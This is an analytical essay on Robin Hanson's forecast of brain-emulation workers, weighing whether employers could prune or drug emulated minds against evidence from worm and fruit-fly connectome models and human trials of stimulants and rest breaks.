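Hanson supports this with a comparison to aging software. *Why Does Software Rot?* argues that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had objected that some of the most useful programs are old and heavily patched. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of the Linux operating system for 1980s-style personal computers, and it now runs much of the internet and Android phones.

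Hanson replied by dividing a system into architecture and content. Content is whatever a programmer can add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. He thinks that Linux could grow so large because its architecture suited a stable problem, and that programmers usually have to start again when a new problem needs a different architecture. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he adds that complex systems rarely develop parts an engineer could swap out as they adapt. Designers sometimes report stopping a program from decaying, but mostly when the program is small and simple, its environment is stable, or they have put in an extraordinary amount of work.

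The comparison is a good reason to doubt that engineers could soon redesign a brain, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could delete parts of one. An old program that nobody dares to restructure may still run after a programmer disables a feature. An employer may also care little about flexibility. If the firm will only ever use the lawyer to draft one type of contract, it doesn't matter much that she could no longer retrain as a plumber.

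A programmer who disables a feature usually has the source code, though, and the owner of an emulation does not. Hanson (2016) made this point to Rafal Smigrodzki, a critic of the book, in *Critical take on The Age of Em* on the Extropians' mailing list. He asked Smigrodzki to imagine an engineer with dozens of decades-old financial programs that all do similar things. The engineer has only the object code, which is the version a machine runs, and not the more readable source code. Extracting one generic financial program from them would be very hard, and Hanson thinks that extracting a generic human mind from scanned brains would be hard in the same way.

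Smigrodzki answered that brains are much more modular than this and organize themselves from a small number of principles. He cited brain-machine interfaces, in which a few hundred electrodes and some signal-processing software let a person move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum, some structures beneath the cortex, and the spinal cord. He argued that if crude equipment can do that, an engineer with access to every cell of an emulation should be able to do far more, perhaps keeping someone's important memories and attitudes and discarding the rest. Hanson replied that one example does not show that a brain is more modular than most software.

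The example counts against Hanson's early period, because prostheses already exist and nobody would have to wait for a theory of the brain. But it concerns only the path from an intention to a coarse movement. A contract lawyer in a virtual office has little use for fine control of her muscles, so an employer might well replace much of that path with simpler software. The interface gives no comparable reason to think an engineer could remove something from the middle of her legal reasoning.

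### Finding cuts by trial and error

Employers may not need to understand a cut if they can try it. *sciam blog article* (Smigrodzki 2016), an earlier message to the same list, accepted that the brainstem is tangled and hard to decipher. But Smigrodzki thought the cortex was modular and probably ran a fairly uniform algorithm. He had spent several years searching unsuccessfully for genes that help wire part of the brain. Altering a mouse, measuring the effect and starting the next round takes between six months and a couple of years, whereas a programmer can change code and see the first results in five minutes. Smigrodzki put the overall difference in time and cost at about four orders of magnitude.

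He concluded that general AI would arrive long before anyone uploaded a mouse, but noted that neuroscience might speed up once researchers could experiment on neuronal circuits in a computer. An emulation would let them do that, so the ignorance Hanson relies on would start to shrink as soon as the emulation economy began.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon made the case for the kind of trials that Shulman's superorganisms would run. She argued that engineers could improve brains as evolution did, by trying variations, though she agreed that a brain looks a lot like spaghetti code and that nobody designed it for modular improvement. Hanson had described something similar in 1994. He thought someone would probably combine crude modifications, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, with repeated runs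 from an identical starting point if this was an effective way to change an upload's values. He hoped this would be unnecessary because people's values already vary so much.

By a rough calculation, the search would take little hardware time per copy. Suppose a firm makes a thousand altered versions of the lawyer and tests each one for a subjective month at a thousand times human speed. The test takes 43 minutes of real time and uses 720,000 subjective hours of hardware. If the firm then makes a million copies of the best version, each copy's share is about 43 subjective minutes. A version that needs 10 percent less hardware would save that much in a little over seven subjective hours of running.

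The harder problem is the number of possible cuts. If a brain had 100 separable regions, there would be about 10²⁹ ways to remove 50 of them, far too many to test. A firm could instead remove one region at a time, always choosing the deletion that does the least harm. Getting down to 50 regions would then take at most 3,775 trials, because the firm has 100 candidates in the first round, 99 in the next, and so on. This works if harm builds up gradually, but it could miss cases where removing either of two regions alone is ruinous and removing both is harmless. The firm should stop once the next deletion would cost more than it saves. How far it would get depends on how interdependent brain parts are, which Hanson and Smigrodzki disagreed about.

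The firm would also keep only the abilities it tested. If it scored versions of the lawyer by how many correct leases they drafted in a month, it might remove whatever lets her notice that a client is lying. Clients would eventually find out and the firm would lose business to competitors, but that could take a while if the failure was rare. Hanson's point that a wandering mind helps a worker find hidden problems applies here, since those problems are the easiest to leave out of a test.

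Trial and error is the most serious challenge to Hanson's forecast for the early period, because it doesn't require the understanding that he assumes people will lack. The resulting minds wouldn't necessarily be inhuman. If most useful deletions remove duplicate mental tools, the search could produce an emulated lawyer who costs less to run but whom her friends would still recognize.

### The help-line worker who doesn't mind insults

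An employer could change a worker a great deal without deleting any large part of her brain. In the comments on Hanson's post about human-like software, one reader imagined an emulation on a help line without the normal concern for status. Callers could swear at her all day without offending her. She would still have to recognize that a caller was angry, but would not react as humans usually do. The same reader expected employers to remove programmers' sexual drives and desire for personal glory, and thought that emulations sorting satellite photographs might not need speech.

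Removing her sensitivity to insults might save very little hardware, but it would pay because she could take more calls before she needed a rest, if she needed one at all. This is closer to what Alexander predicted with drugged workers than to leaving out a brain region. It could come early because it needs only a successful tweak.

It is also a weaker objection to Hanson than it seems, because he already expects reduced inclinations, and the worker keeps the capacity to understand an insult. The reader would reply that even a fairly small change in behavior can make people stop seeing something as human. Once a thousand tweaks are available, an emulation could keep every major capacity and still want almost nothing that a human wants. Hanson's forecast that capacities survive would then be correct but not very reassuring.

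The reader also wanted to remove people's constant worry about being taken advantage of, but that worry might be what stops a help-line worker from giving a stranger access to somebody else's account. Whether an employer could remove the hurt and keep the suspicion depends on whether the same brain mechanisms produce both, which nobody knows yet.

Another reader asked why closer cooperation between minds should lead to such losses. Speech and higher-level thinking are valuable inside firms, and cells kept most of their machinery when they became parts of larger organisms. Many systems that support multicellular life began in single cells, where they served a different purpose. The comparison supports Hanson's view that old parts acquire new uses. But a cell in a larger organism also gives up much of its independence, so the comparison is not entirely reassuring for employees.

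### From workers to components

If emulations became easy to alter, an employer might go beyond making an emulated lawyer cheaper and replace her with components derived from human brains, such as one that recalls precedents and another that checks wording. Neither component would be a person. The employer wants faster output, complete attention to the task, and quick connections to other programs and data sources. Components would be simpler to use because the firm could switch them on and off as it liked, while a worker with her own interests may refuse a task or attract regulators and protesters. An economy that ran on such components would no longer be an economy of emulated people.

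This argument requires far more control over brains than Hanson assumes for the early period, so it seems to apply only to the long run. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to think that brain-derived components might come before whole emulations. Researchers learn about the brain piecemeal, and some parts are much easier to scan, model and run than others. Anyone close to emulating a whole brain would probably have been able to emulate useful pieces of one for some time, and AI developers would have built on those pieces. The company Flourish already has half a billion dollars in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect data that would help discover the brain's core algorithm.

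However, the post uses "partial brain emulation" broadly enough to include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, which is very different from a lawyer who has lost her ear for music. It also gives Hanson some support by arguing that deleting particular cell types, circuits or brain regions would often be quite damaging, even if some deletions left a mind that worked to some extent. Useful pieces of brain could therefore become available early as ingredients for AI, while whole minds remained difficult to prune. That would threaten Hanson's scenario because employers could use AI instead of emulations, not because the emulations they hired would be different.

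Salamon and Shulman concluded that whole brain emulation "is not a stable state", partly because emulated researchers could design other kinds of AI faster than humans can, and partly because competition can wear away values. Salamon cited Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, about a world in which engineers can produce job skills without the traits that usually accompany them. She also warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast".

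Hanson could accept nearly all of this as a description of how the emulation era ends, since his forecast covers only the period before engineers can substantially redesign brains. But his forecast depends on that ability arriving late, which is harder to defend given how fast emulations could run. In Salamon's example, a project has a four-year lead and its emulations run a thousand times faster than humans, which gives them four thousand years of working time. If some of those emulations were neuroscientists, they could learn a great deal about brains in little calendar time. Hanson's best answer is that redesign may require a way to build complex systems that don't rot. He suspects there is no easy way to do this, so the age of em could last longer than he first guessed.

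### Whether anything human-like could win in the long run

Hanson also doubts that human-like minds are bound to lose to other software after the early period. *Can Human-Like Software Win?* argues that the software in human brains has run on hardware that hardly improves, while other software has had better machines every year. Once both run on the same machines, the winner depends on software quality. Ordinary programs have the advantage of decades of work fitting them to computers, but human minds fit existing languages, firms, laws and governments.

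In August 2017, Hanson ran two informal polls of his Twitter followers. Only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kind of software people already wrote. Those who expected it to lose mostly thought that entirely new kinds of software would appear. Hanson took this to reflect a general belief that competition brings change, since the usual complaints about human minds, such as their biases and unreliable memory, did not explain why new software should beat the familiar kind.

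The polls show only what his followers thought, and events have since favored those who expected something new. Large language models learned from human writing, so they too fit human languages and institutions fairly well. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a leading language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at about $40,000 an hour. Pruning that made the emulation ten times cheaper would still leave it far more expensive than the language model. At those prices, both whole and pruned emulations would lose to AI in most office work, and employers would have a reason to run them only where they needed a particular person or something else that AI could not supply.

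Even if human-like software did win, the winners might not closely resemble today's humans. Hanson claimed only that such software is at least as likely as its known competitors to have winning descendants, and he expected those descendants to change a lot. *Can Humans Be The FORTRAN Of Creatures?*, whose title refers to a 1950s programming language still in use, describes the conditions for anything distinctively human to last. If human nature is too rigid, better-adapted creatures will replace humans when circumstances change, but if it is too flexible, humans will adapt until very little of them is left. Distinctive human features would survive only in minds flexible enough to stay employed but too tangled for their owners to remove everything the work doesn't need.

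## What brain emulation projects have shown so far

Researchers can already test how much the parts of some brains depend on one another by running models of small nervous systems and switching parts off. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten features and found none that did well on all ten. Models commonly lack a realistic body, the chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond, or the ability to learn. In that sense every brain model so far is a partial emulation, but the builders mostly left things out because they lacked data or computing power, and nobody had shown that the missing parts were unnecessary.

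### Forty years of work on a worm

The nematode *C. elegans* has roughly 300 neurons, so it ought to be one of the easiest animals to emulate. In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published its connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections pieced together from several worms. The map doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the next, which a modeler also needs to know.

OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, tried to simulate a whole worm from its cells up. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a cell's electrical signals, so the project estimated the rest from similar channels in other animals. The virtual worm could crawl, but in the version its builders described in 2018, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so it could not sense its surroundings. Alexander had already called the field's history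 "a litany of failures" in his 2016 *Book Review*.

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model with 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, added the missing feedback. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings, filled in the others by analogy, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The virtual worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical, as a real one does. Removing the neurons' branches or the connections between cells changed activity throughout the network and made it harder for the worm to move forward.

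The simulated worm BAAIWorm can steer with fewer than half of a real worm's neurons, but its builders tuned the remaining connections to make up for the missing neurons, and they tested only one behavior. The result therefore doesn't show that a worm could do without the other neurons. An employer who removed half of an emulated lawyer's neurons would similarly have to retune the rest.

Wiring is also a poor guide to which parts of a brain matter. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated a worm's neurons with light and measured how signals traveled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from those expected from the connectome, partly because neurons release chemicals that act on cells they aren't connected to. No worm simulation in their review included these chemicals. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in up to half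 of their connections. If human brains vary at least as much, a firm that found a profitable cut in one clan might have to repeat much of the search for the next.

### A fly brain that responds to sugar

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of the brain of one adult female fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting the result. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the connectome into a running model of 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024).

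The model is very simple. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives while its charge slowly leaks away. If its voltage rises from −52 to −45 millivolts, it fires and resets. The team took the number of synapses between cells from the map and used software predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger to decide whether that neuron excites or inhibits others. They tuned only one number, the strength of a single synapse. They left out the cells' shapes, direct electrical connections, hormones, hunger and learning, and assumed that every neuron stays silent until something stimulates it.

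When the team activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, a motor neuron called MN9 fired. In a real fly, MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the tube the fly eats through. MN9 fired in every run with the correct wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths, so the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

The team then compared the model with live flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watching whether the proboscis moved. It moved for 10 of the 11 types for which the model had predicted movement, and for 4 of the 95 for which it had predicted none. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. However, most of these neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 percent. Across all 164 predictions the team tested, 91 percent were correct,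 or 84 percent excluding this experiment, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

### Which parts a fly can lose

Even when the sugar neurons fired at the fastest rate the team tried, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded. A neuron that never fires has no effect in this model, so an engineer could delete the other 99.6 percent and the virtual fly would react to sugar exactly as before. This much pruning works in the model because it assumes that neurons are silent by default. Real fly neurons often fire spontaneously, and by 2025 nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron at its natural background rate. The deleted neurons would also include nearly all those the fly needs for anything other than reacting to sugar.

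Silencing neurons that do respond is more informative. Shiu and colleagues found 47 neurons in the model that responded to sugar and could each make MN9 fire on their own. They silenced these one at a time, and only 14 of the silencings reduced MN9's firing by at least 20 percent at one or more of the sugar levels they tried. The other 33 neurons were individually dispensable by that test, which fits Hanson's guess that brains contain more tools than any one task needs. But removing all 33 at once might still reduce MN9's firing, since some may be backups for others.

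Silencing a neuron generally did the most harm when the sugar signal was weak. With a strong signal, other routes to MN9 could make up for the loss. An employer who tested pruned lawyers on straightforward leases might therefore miss the damage until a lease contained a faint sign of trouble.

Tests on live flies mostly confirmed the model's predictions about silencing neurons. The team chose 11 neurons that respond to water in the model. They expected six to matter for drinking, and silencing five of those six made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water. They expected the remaining five of the 11 not to matter, and were right about four.

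Whether one function survives the loss of another depends on how much circuitry they share. In the model, sugar activates 377 neurons and water 391 when each drives MN9 equally hard, and 250 neurons respond to both. Removing every neuron that responds to water would remove two-thirds of the neurons that respond to sugar. In live flies, silencing the sugar-tasting neurons also made them less likely to drink. Sugar and bitter tastes share only two neurons, so an engineer could remove the bitter pathway and leave the sugar pathway almost untouched. But bitter tastes normally stop a fly from eating, so without them it would accept food it should refuse, and a firm that scored its flies by how much sugar they ate would count this as an improvement.

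The model was least reliable about cells that inhibit others or rely on slower chemical signals. Real flies need a cell type called Usnea to start feeding, but in the model it is neither necessary nor sufficient, so an engineer who relied on the model would have deleted it as useless. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small signaling proteins that the model omits. Blocking neuropeptide production in those cells alone had an effect resembling that of silencing them.

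A newer map, which covers the fly's entire nervous system, gives some support to Smigrodzki's view that brains are modular. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, much of the fly's behavior comes from local circuits working together throughout the nervous system. Local circuits should be easier to remove cleanly than one central controller. This is most plausible for movement, which an emulated office worker needs least, and the map doesn't show that legal reasoning divides up the same way.

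### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain model to a virtual body, which led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and then eats. The company attributed these behaviors to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" in its announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The company also said the brain model was 95 percent accurate, which matches the result of the proboscis experiment but not the overall figure of 91 percent.

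A later technical post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest. The brain is mainly Shiu's model, with a separate model of the visual system attached. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain, reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body (a real fly has more than a thousand), and uses it to set the fly's speed, steering and other actions. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these few neurons affects the body, and the leg movements come from controllers trained to imitate real flies. The company called the visual activity somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

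The brain model determines roughly when to turn, clean or eat, while other software computes how to walk. *The cyborg fly* (2026) describes a similar division, in which reflexes still work when engineered parts replace the fly's muscles, but coordination needs stand-ins.

Realistic movement is weak evidence that a brain model is correct. Tuthill and colleagues (*The digital sphinx*, 2026) showed this by attaching a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked like a fly. They called it "biologically meaningless", since a worm has no legs and the training had made up for the wrong brain. If an employer pruned part of an emulated worker's brain and trained other software to fill the gap, her work might likewise look normal even though the software was doing most of it.

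The risk of overinterpreting brain maps grew in September 2026, when researchers published the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fly, about 166,000 neurons in all. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) described it as the largest brain map to date. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had learned a single track, did not generalize to others, and made little use of what it saw.

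A model from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia is more convincing because its builders compared its internal activity with a real fly's. Xu Yue (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movements"), reported on its presentation that November. The team connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to their corresponding neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in live flies. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked straight made it turn. The method still relies on machine learning to fill in what the brain map leaves out.

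### Pieces of mouse and rat cortex

Researchers have mapped only parts of mammalian brains. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimeter of the same tissue. The map, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses but covers only 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain. By January 2025, people had checked just over 1,700 of the long fibers that carry signals out of neurons. MICrONS produced data rather than an emulation, so it has not reproduced any behavior. Because the wiring and the activity come from the same animal, modelers can test how well one predicts the other.

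The Blue Brain Project built a much larger model of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Nobody had mapped the actual wiring, so the project placed digital neurons according to measured densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the totals matched experiments. The model reproduced the cortex's response to a touch on the whiskers, and switching off selected neurons gave results like those in live animals. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that quite different settings can produce the same overall activity. A cut that does no harm in such a model might therefore do severe harm in a real rat's brain.

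### What a fly cannot show about a lawyer

Shiu's team tested their predictions on other flies, because making the map had destroyed the original's brain. Their results show that the model captures something flies have in common. An emulation of a lawyer would also have to reproduce what makes her different from other lawyers. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right. None of the tests above checked whether a model had kept the habits of the fly it came from.

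Feeding and grooming are also largely inborn, whereas drafting a contract depends on years of learning. Experiments on a model that cannot learn cannot show which parts of a brain store a lawyer's knowledge, or what else would be lost by removing them. The tests measure whether a proboscis moves, so they could not detect a loss of humor or affection, or show whether a faithful emulation would be conscious.

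Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that the human brain has about a million times as many neurons as the fly's. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimeter, roughly a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. The silencing experiments show that a brain can have spare routes for one task and shared routes for two others, but they can't show how much of a lawyer's brain an employer could remove without harming the lawyer's work.

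### Hanson's timing premise

Hanson forecast that emulations might be cheap within about a century and that other AI would keep advancing as slowly as researchers had told him. At that pace, AI would cover only another 25 to 50 percent of the distance to human ability in a century, so he expected it to be less than halfway there when emulations arrived.

Zanichelli and colleagues think that faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain is likely "a few decades" away. Costs have fallen quickly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the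 tracing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer AI methods have cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimeter samples. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall by more than 90 percent.

Hanson's estimate for AI has fared badly. Ten years after his book came out, AI systems write software, draft contracts and prove new theorems, while the most advanced brain emulations are of flies, and these still need help to walk. Nobody has agreed on how to measure "halfway to human ability", so a defender of Hanson could point to whatever AI still does poorly. But his scenario requires a long period in which employers want emulated workers because nothing else can do their jobs, and AI can already do a growing share of office work.

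Emulation is unlikely to arrive before capable AI, because it now depends on AI. Better microscopes and AI tracing reduced the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on fish. A breakthrough in AI would probably bring emulation closer, and a long slowdown would delay both. The first emulated lawyer will therefore almost certainly enter a labor market where capable software is already widespread.

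Competition from other software weakens the case for pruning. A stripped-down emulation suits work that needs only a few faculties and is easy to check, such as sorting satellite photographs or drafting one type of contract. Those jobs are also the easiest to hand to other software. A firm that already uses such software for them has little reason to pay for research into which parts of a mind it could cut.

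Work that depends on trust may be an exception. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers whether emulations could increase the supply of trusted human thinking while AI becomes superhuman. Clients who wanted such thinking would have good reason to refuse cuts to an emulation, since each cut would make it less certain that the judgment was still the person's own. Emulations might then stay more human than Alexander feared, but with a far smaller market than Hanson expected.

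Advanced AI could also do neuroscience. If AI systems had already worked out how brains function, their owners could edit an emulation from its first day, and the early period of ignorance that Hanson describes might never happen. Employers would be much better at pruning minds, though they would have less reason to do it.

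## What studies of human workers say about focus, drugs and rest

In 2016, Alexander and Hanson disagreed about whether employers would profit most from workers who think only about their work. In his *Book Review*, Alexander expected that workers with suppressed sexual desire, a permanent stimulant and a reward center controlled by their employer would never think, or want to think, about anything but their current task. He wasn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious, because "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness".

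Alexander placed these workers near the end of a process described by the writer Nick Land. In that process, companies replace their employees, managers and shareholders with software wherever that raises profits, until the economy consists of machines making things for other machines. Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between that economy and one run by fully altered emulations.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson doubted that drugs to make Alexander daydream less and forget about sex would make him more productive overall. Alexander worked full time as a psychiatrist and still wrote long, careful essays, and Hanson thought an emulation economy would want many copies of him much as he is. Hanson also called the productivity gains from breaks robust and thought they don't depend much on motivation.

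Nobody can test this on emulations yet, but researchers have given human volunteers stimulants and breaks and measured how well they worked.

### Stimulants and hard problems

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 a set of puzzles. Each puzzle listed 10 or 12 items with different weights and values, and the participant had to find the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. Taking the items with the most value for their weight often misses the best set. Many decisions at work resemble this puzzle, such as a lawyer's choice of which concessions to demand with limited bargaining power.

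Each participant came to four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session, without knowing which was which. An hour and a half after each dose, they tried eight problems twice each.

The drugs made participants work harder. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem on methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine. They also moved six or seven more items in and out of the set. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants were no more likely to find the best answer, which they did about half the time. The sets they chose were worth very slightly less on average, and each move added less value on all three drugs.

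People who gained more per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug, while those below average on the placebo tended to be above average on the drugs. The correlations ranged from −0.21 for dextroamphetamine to −0.55 for modafinil. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the drugs made people search less systematically. On the drugs, people's first full set of items had fewer items in common with the best set, and they then spent longer rearranging it.

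These results are discouraging for an employer who hopes to drug emulated workers. The employer pays for every hour an emulation experiences, so a worker who takes longer to reach the same answer costs more. The employer would also want to copy the best performers, who lost the most from the drugs. But the volunteers took single doses, and being the best of 40 people at this puzzle is very different from being one of the world's best lawyers. Bowman and colleagues also note that earlier studies found mild improvements on tasks with uncertain outcomes, where random exploration does less harm.

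Other trials of stimulants in healthy people give little reason to expect large gains. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall (a mixture of amphetamine salts) large enough to detect medium-sized effects. The researchers found no effect on any of their many measures of memory, creativity and executive functions such as planning. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* notes that some studies of methylphenidate in healthy people found benefits, while others found no effect or even harm.

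### Tired, bored or unfocused

Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, suggest a reason for these mixed results. They used brain scans of 5,795 children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a prescribed stimulant that morning, to see which brain regions were active together. The largest differences were in regions linked to wakefulness, followed by networks that help people anticipate rewards and remember how to get them. They found no significant difference in the networks usually associated with attention, although the sample gave them a 95 percent chance of detecting one. They saw the same main pattern in five healthy adults scanned for about three hours each, on and off methylphenidate.

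The children's performance fits this explanation. Those with ADHD did better on every measure if they took a stimulant. Children who slept too little got better school grades if they took one, about as good as those of well-rested children who took nothing. Children who slept enough and didn't have ADHD reacted about a tenth of a second faster on a stimulant, but their grades and test scores were no better. Parents and doctors decided which children took the drugs, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

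Kay and colleagues think that stimulants make dull tasks seem more worthwhile, so people keep at them longer but don't become more able. If so, stimulants would do little for a spur, who starts her hour well rested, or for emulations who already love their work, since the drugs help less with tasks that people find motivating. The employer would benefit most from giving them to a tired or bored worker who has to keep going for a long time, such as a contract lawyer whose mind keeps drifting to philosophy.

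How these drugs work is not settled. *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* reports that methamphetamine, a stronger stimulant, did change a network associated with sustained attention. That network overlaps with the one for arousal, so the two results may conflict less than they seem.

Drugging tired workers may also make them misjudge their own work. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, modafinil helped sleep-deprived people stay alert but made them worse at judging their own performance. This matters less when an employer can easily check the work, but a lawyer who is too confident to reread a lease could miss an expensive mistake.

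### What an employer could do that a doctor cannot

Alexander could answer that all these results come from pills, which affect the whole brain and the rest of the body, whereas an employer could alter one small region of an emulation's brain and restore her from a backup if the change went wrong. Researchers could also test each change on thousands of copies.

Trials of that size could detect effects far too small to see in an ordinary trial. A researcher needs roughly 16/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. A medium-sized effect of 0.5 requires 64 people per group. An effect of 0.02 requires 40,000 per group, which is impractical for most drug trials but would be easy with emulations. If each of the 80,000 copies worked for an hour and the firm then ran a billion hour-long spurs, the trial would add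 about 0.3 seconds of hardware time per spur. Identical copies would also vary less than 80,000 different people, so the trial could detect even smaller changes in their output.

An employer of emulations also wouldn't need a drug that helps people on average. The volunteers who took modafinil while short of sleep differed consistently in how much it helped them. In the puzzle experiment, some people made more progress with each move on a drug, even though the average fell. Unlike a hospital, an employer of emulations could fill every post with copies of the one person in forty who responds best to a stimulant. An average effect near zero is therefore weak evidence against Alexander's claim.

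It is less clear that a local change would work better than a pill. If Kay and colleagues are right that the drugs work through wakefulness and reward, the attention networks would be the wrong place to start. Bowman and colleagues suspect that the drugs make rewards seem larger and effort seem smaller, while making people worse at choosing what kind of effort to make. If the same circuits produce both effects, a precisely targeted dose would still produce a worker who tries harder and thinks less clearly. Researchers with thousands of copies could probably find a way to separate the effects if different circuits are responsible.

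None of these trials gave an employer direct control over a person's reward center, which would be much more powerful than making a dull task seem a little more worthwhile. The trials support Alexander's prediction that an employer could make people persist, but they don't show that persistent workers would be the most productive at difficult jobs.

### Do breaks pay?

Hanson's claim about breaks is easier to check. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes, covering 22 separate samples and 2,335 people. Some participants stretched or relaxed, while others watched a video or looked at nature. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the break helped.

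| Outcome | Samples | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vigor | 9 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Less fatigue | 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Better performance, all tasks | 15 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.37 |
| Performance on cognitive tasks | 9 | −0.09 | −0.39 to 0.20 |
| Performance on creative tasks | 3 | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.64 |
| Performance on clerical tasks | 2 | 0.56 | 0.01 to 1.12 |

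Short breaks made people feel better, but the overall effect on performance was small and could have been due to chance. Breaks showed no sign of helping with cognitive tasks such as memory tests and mental arithmetic. The gains on creative and clerical tasks fit Hanson's claim better, but they come from five samples in total. These results don't support his description of the gains from breaks as robust, at least for breaks this short.

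A break also has to make up for the working time it takes. An emulation who rests for five minutes in every hour has to be about 9 percent more productive in the other 55 minutes to get as much done as she would without the break. Suppose that one standard deviation of performance equals 20 percent of average output, and that the benefit lasts until the next break. The average effect of 0.16 would then raise her output by about 3 percent, and the effect on creative tasks would raise it by about 8 percent. Only the clerical effect, at about 11 percent, would make up for the lost time, and it is also the least certain number in the table.

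The experiments may underestimate the effect of breaks. In 12 of the 22 samples, the comparison group also took some sort of break, so the researchers were partly comparing one way of resting with another. Performance also improved more when the break was longer, and Albulescu and colleagues suspect that people need more than ten minutes to recover from demanding work. Hanson could be right about lunch breaks and evenings off even if he is wrong about five minutes of stretching. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* reports that, in real workplaces, surgeons who took several short breaks during a three-hour operation were less tired afterwards, and driving examiners who rested between tests ended the day less distressed. These findings are about how people felt, not how much they got done.

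Even if long breaks are essential for humans, Hanson's argument is weaker support for emulations having leisure than it seems, because an employer can replace a tired worker with a rested copy. The need for rest is therefore as much a reason to use spurs, or short-lived copies, as to provide leisure. Hanson's argument works best for the minority of emulations who last, since they have to recover from fatigue instead of ending when they tire.

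### Where a wandering mind might help

Hanson accepts that a wandering mind takes attention away from the current task, but he claims that workers make up for this by noticing things a more focused person would miss. The stimulant and break experiments test this claim only indirectly, because they measured how well people did their assigned task, not what else they noticed.

The experiments on creative work come closest. People generated ideas, took a break of about five minutes, and then did somewhat better than people who carried on. Their minds may have kept returning to the problem during the break, but they might also have done better because they were rested or had forgotten an unhelpful idea they were stuck on. And a worker who gets good ideas during breaks could still be fully focused the rest of the time.

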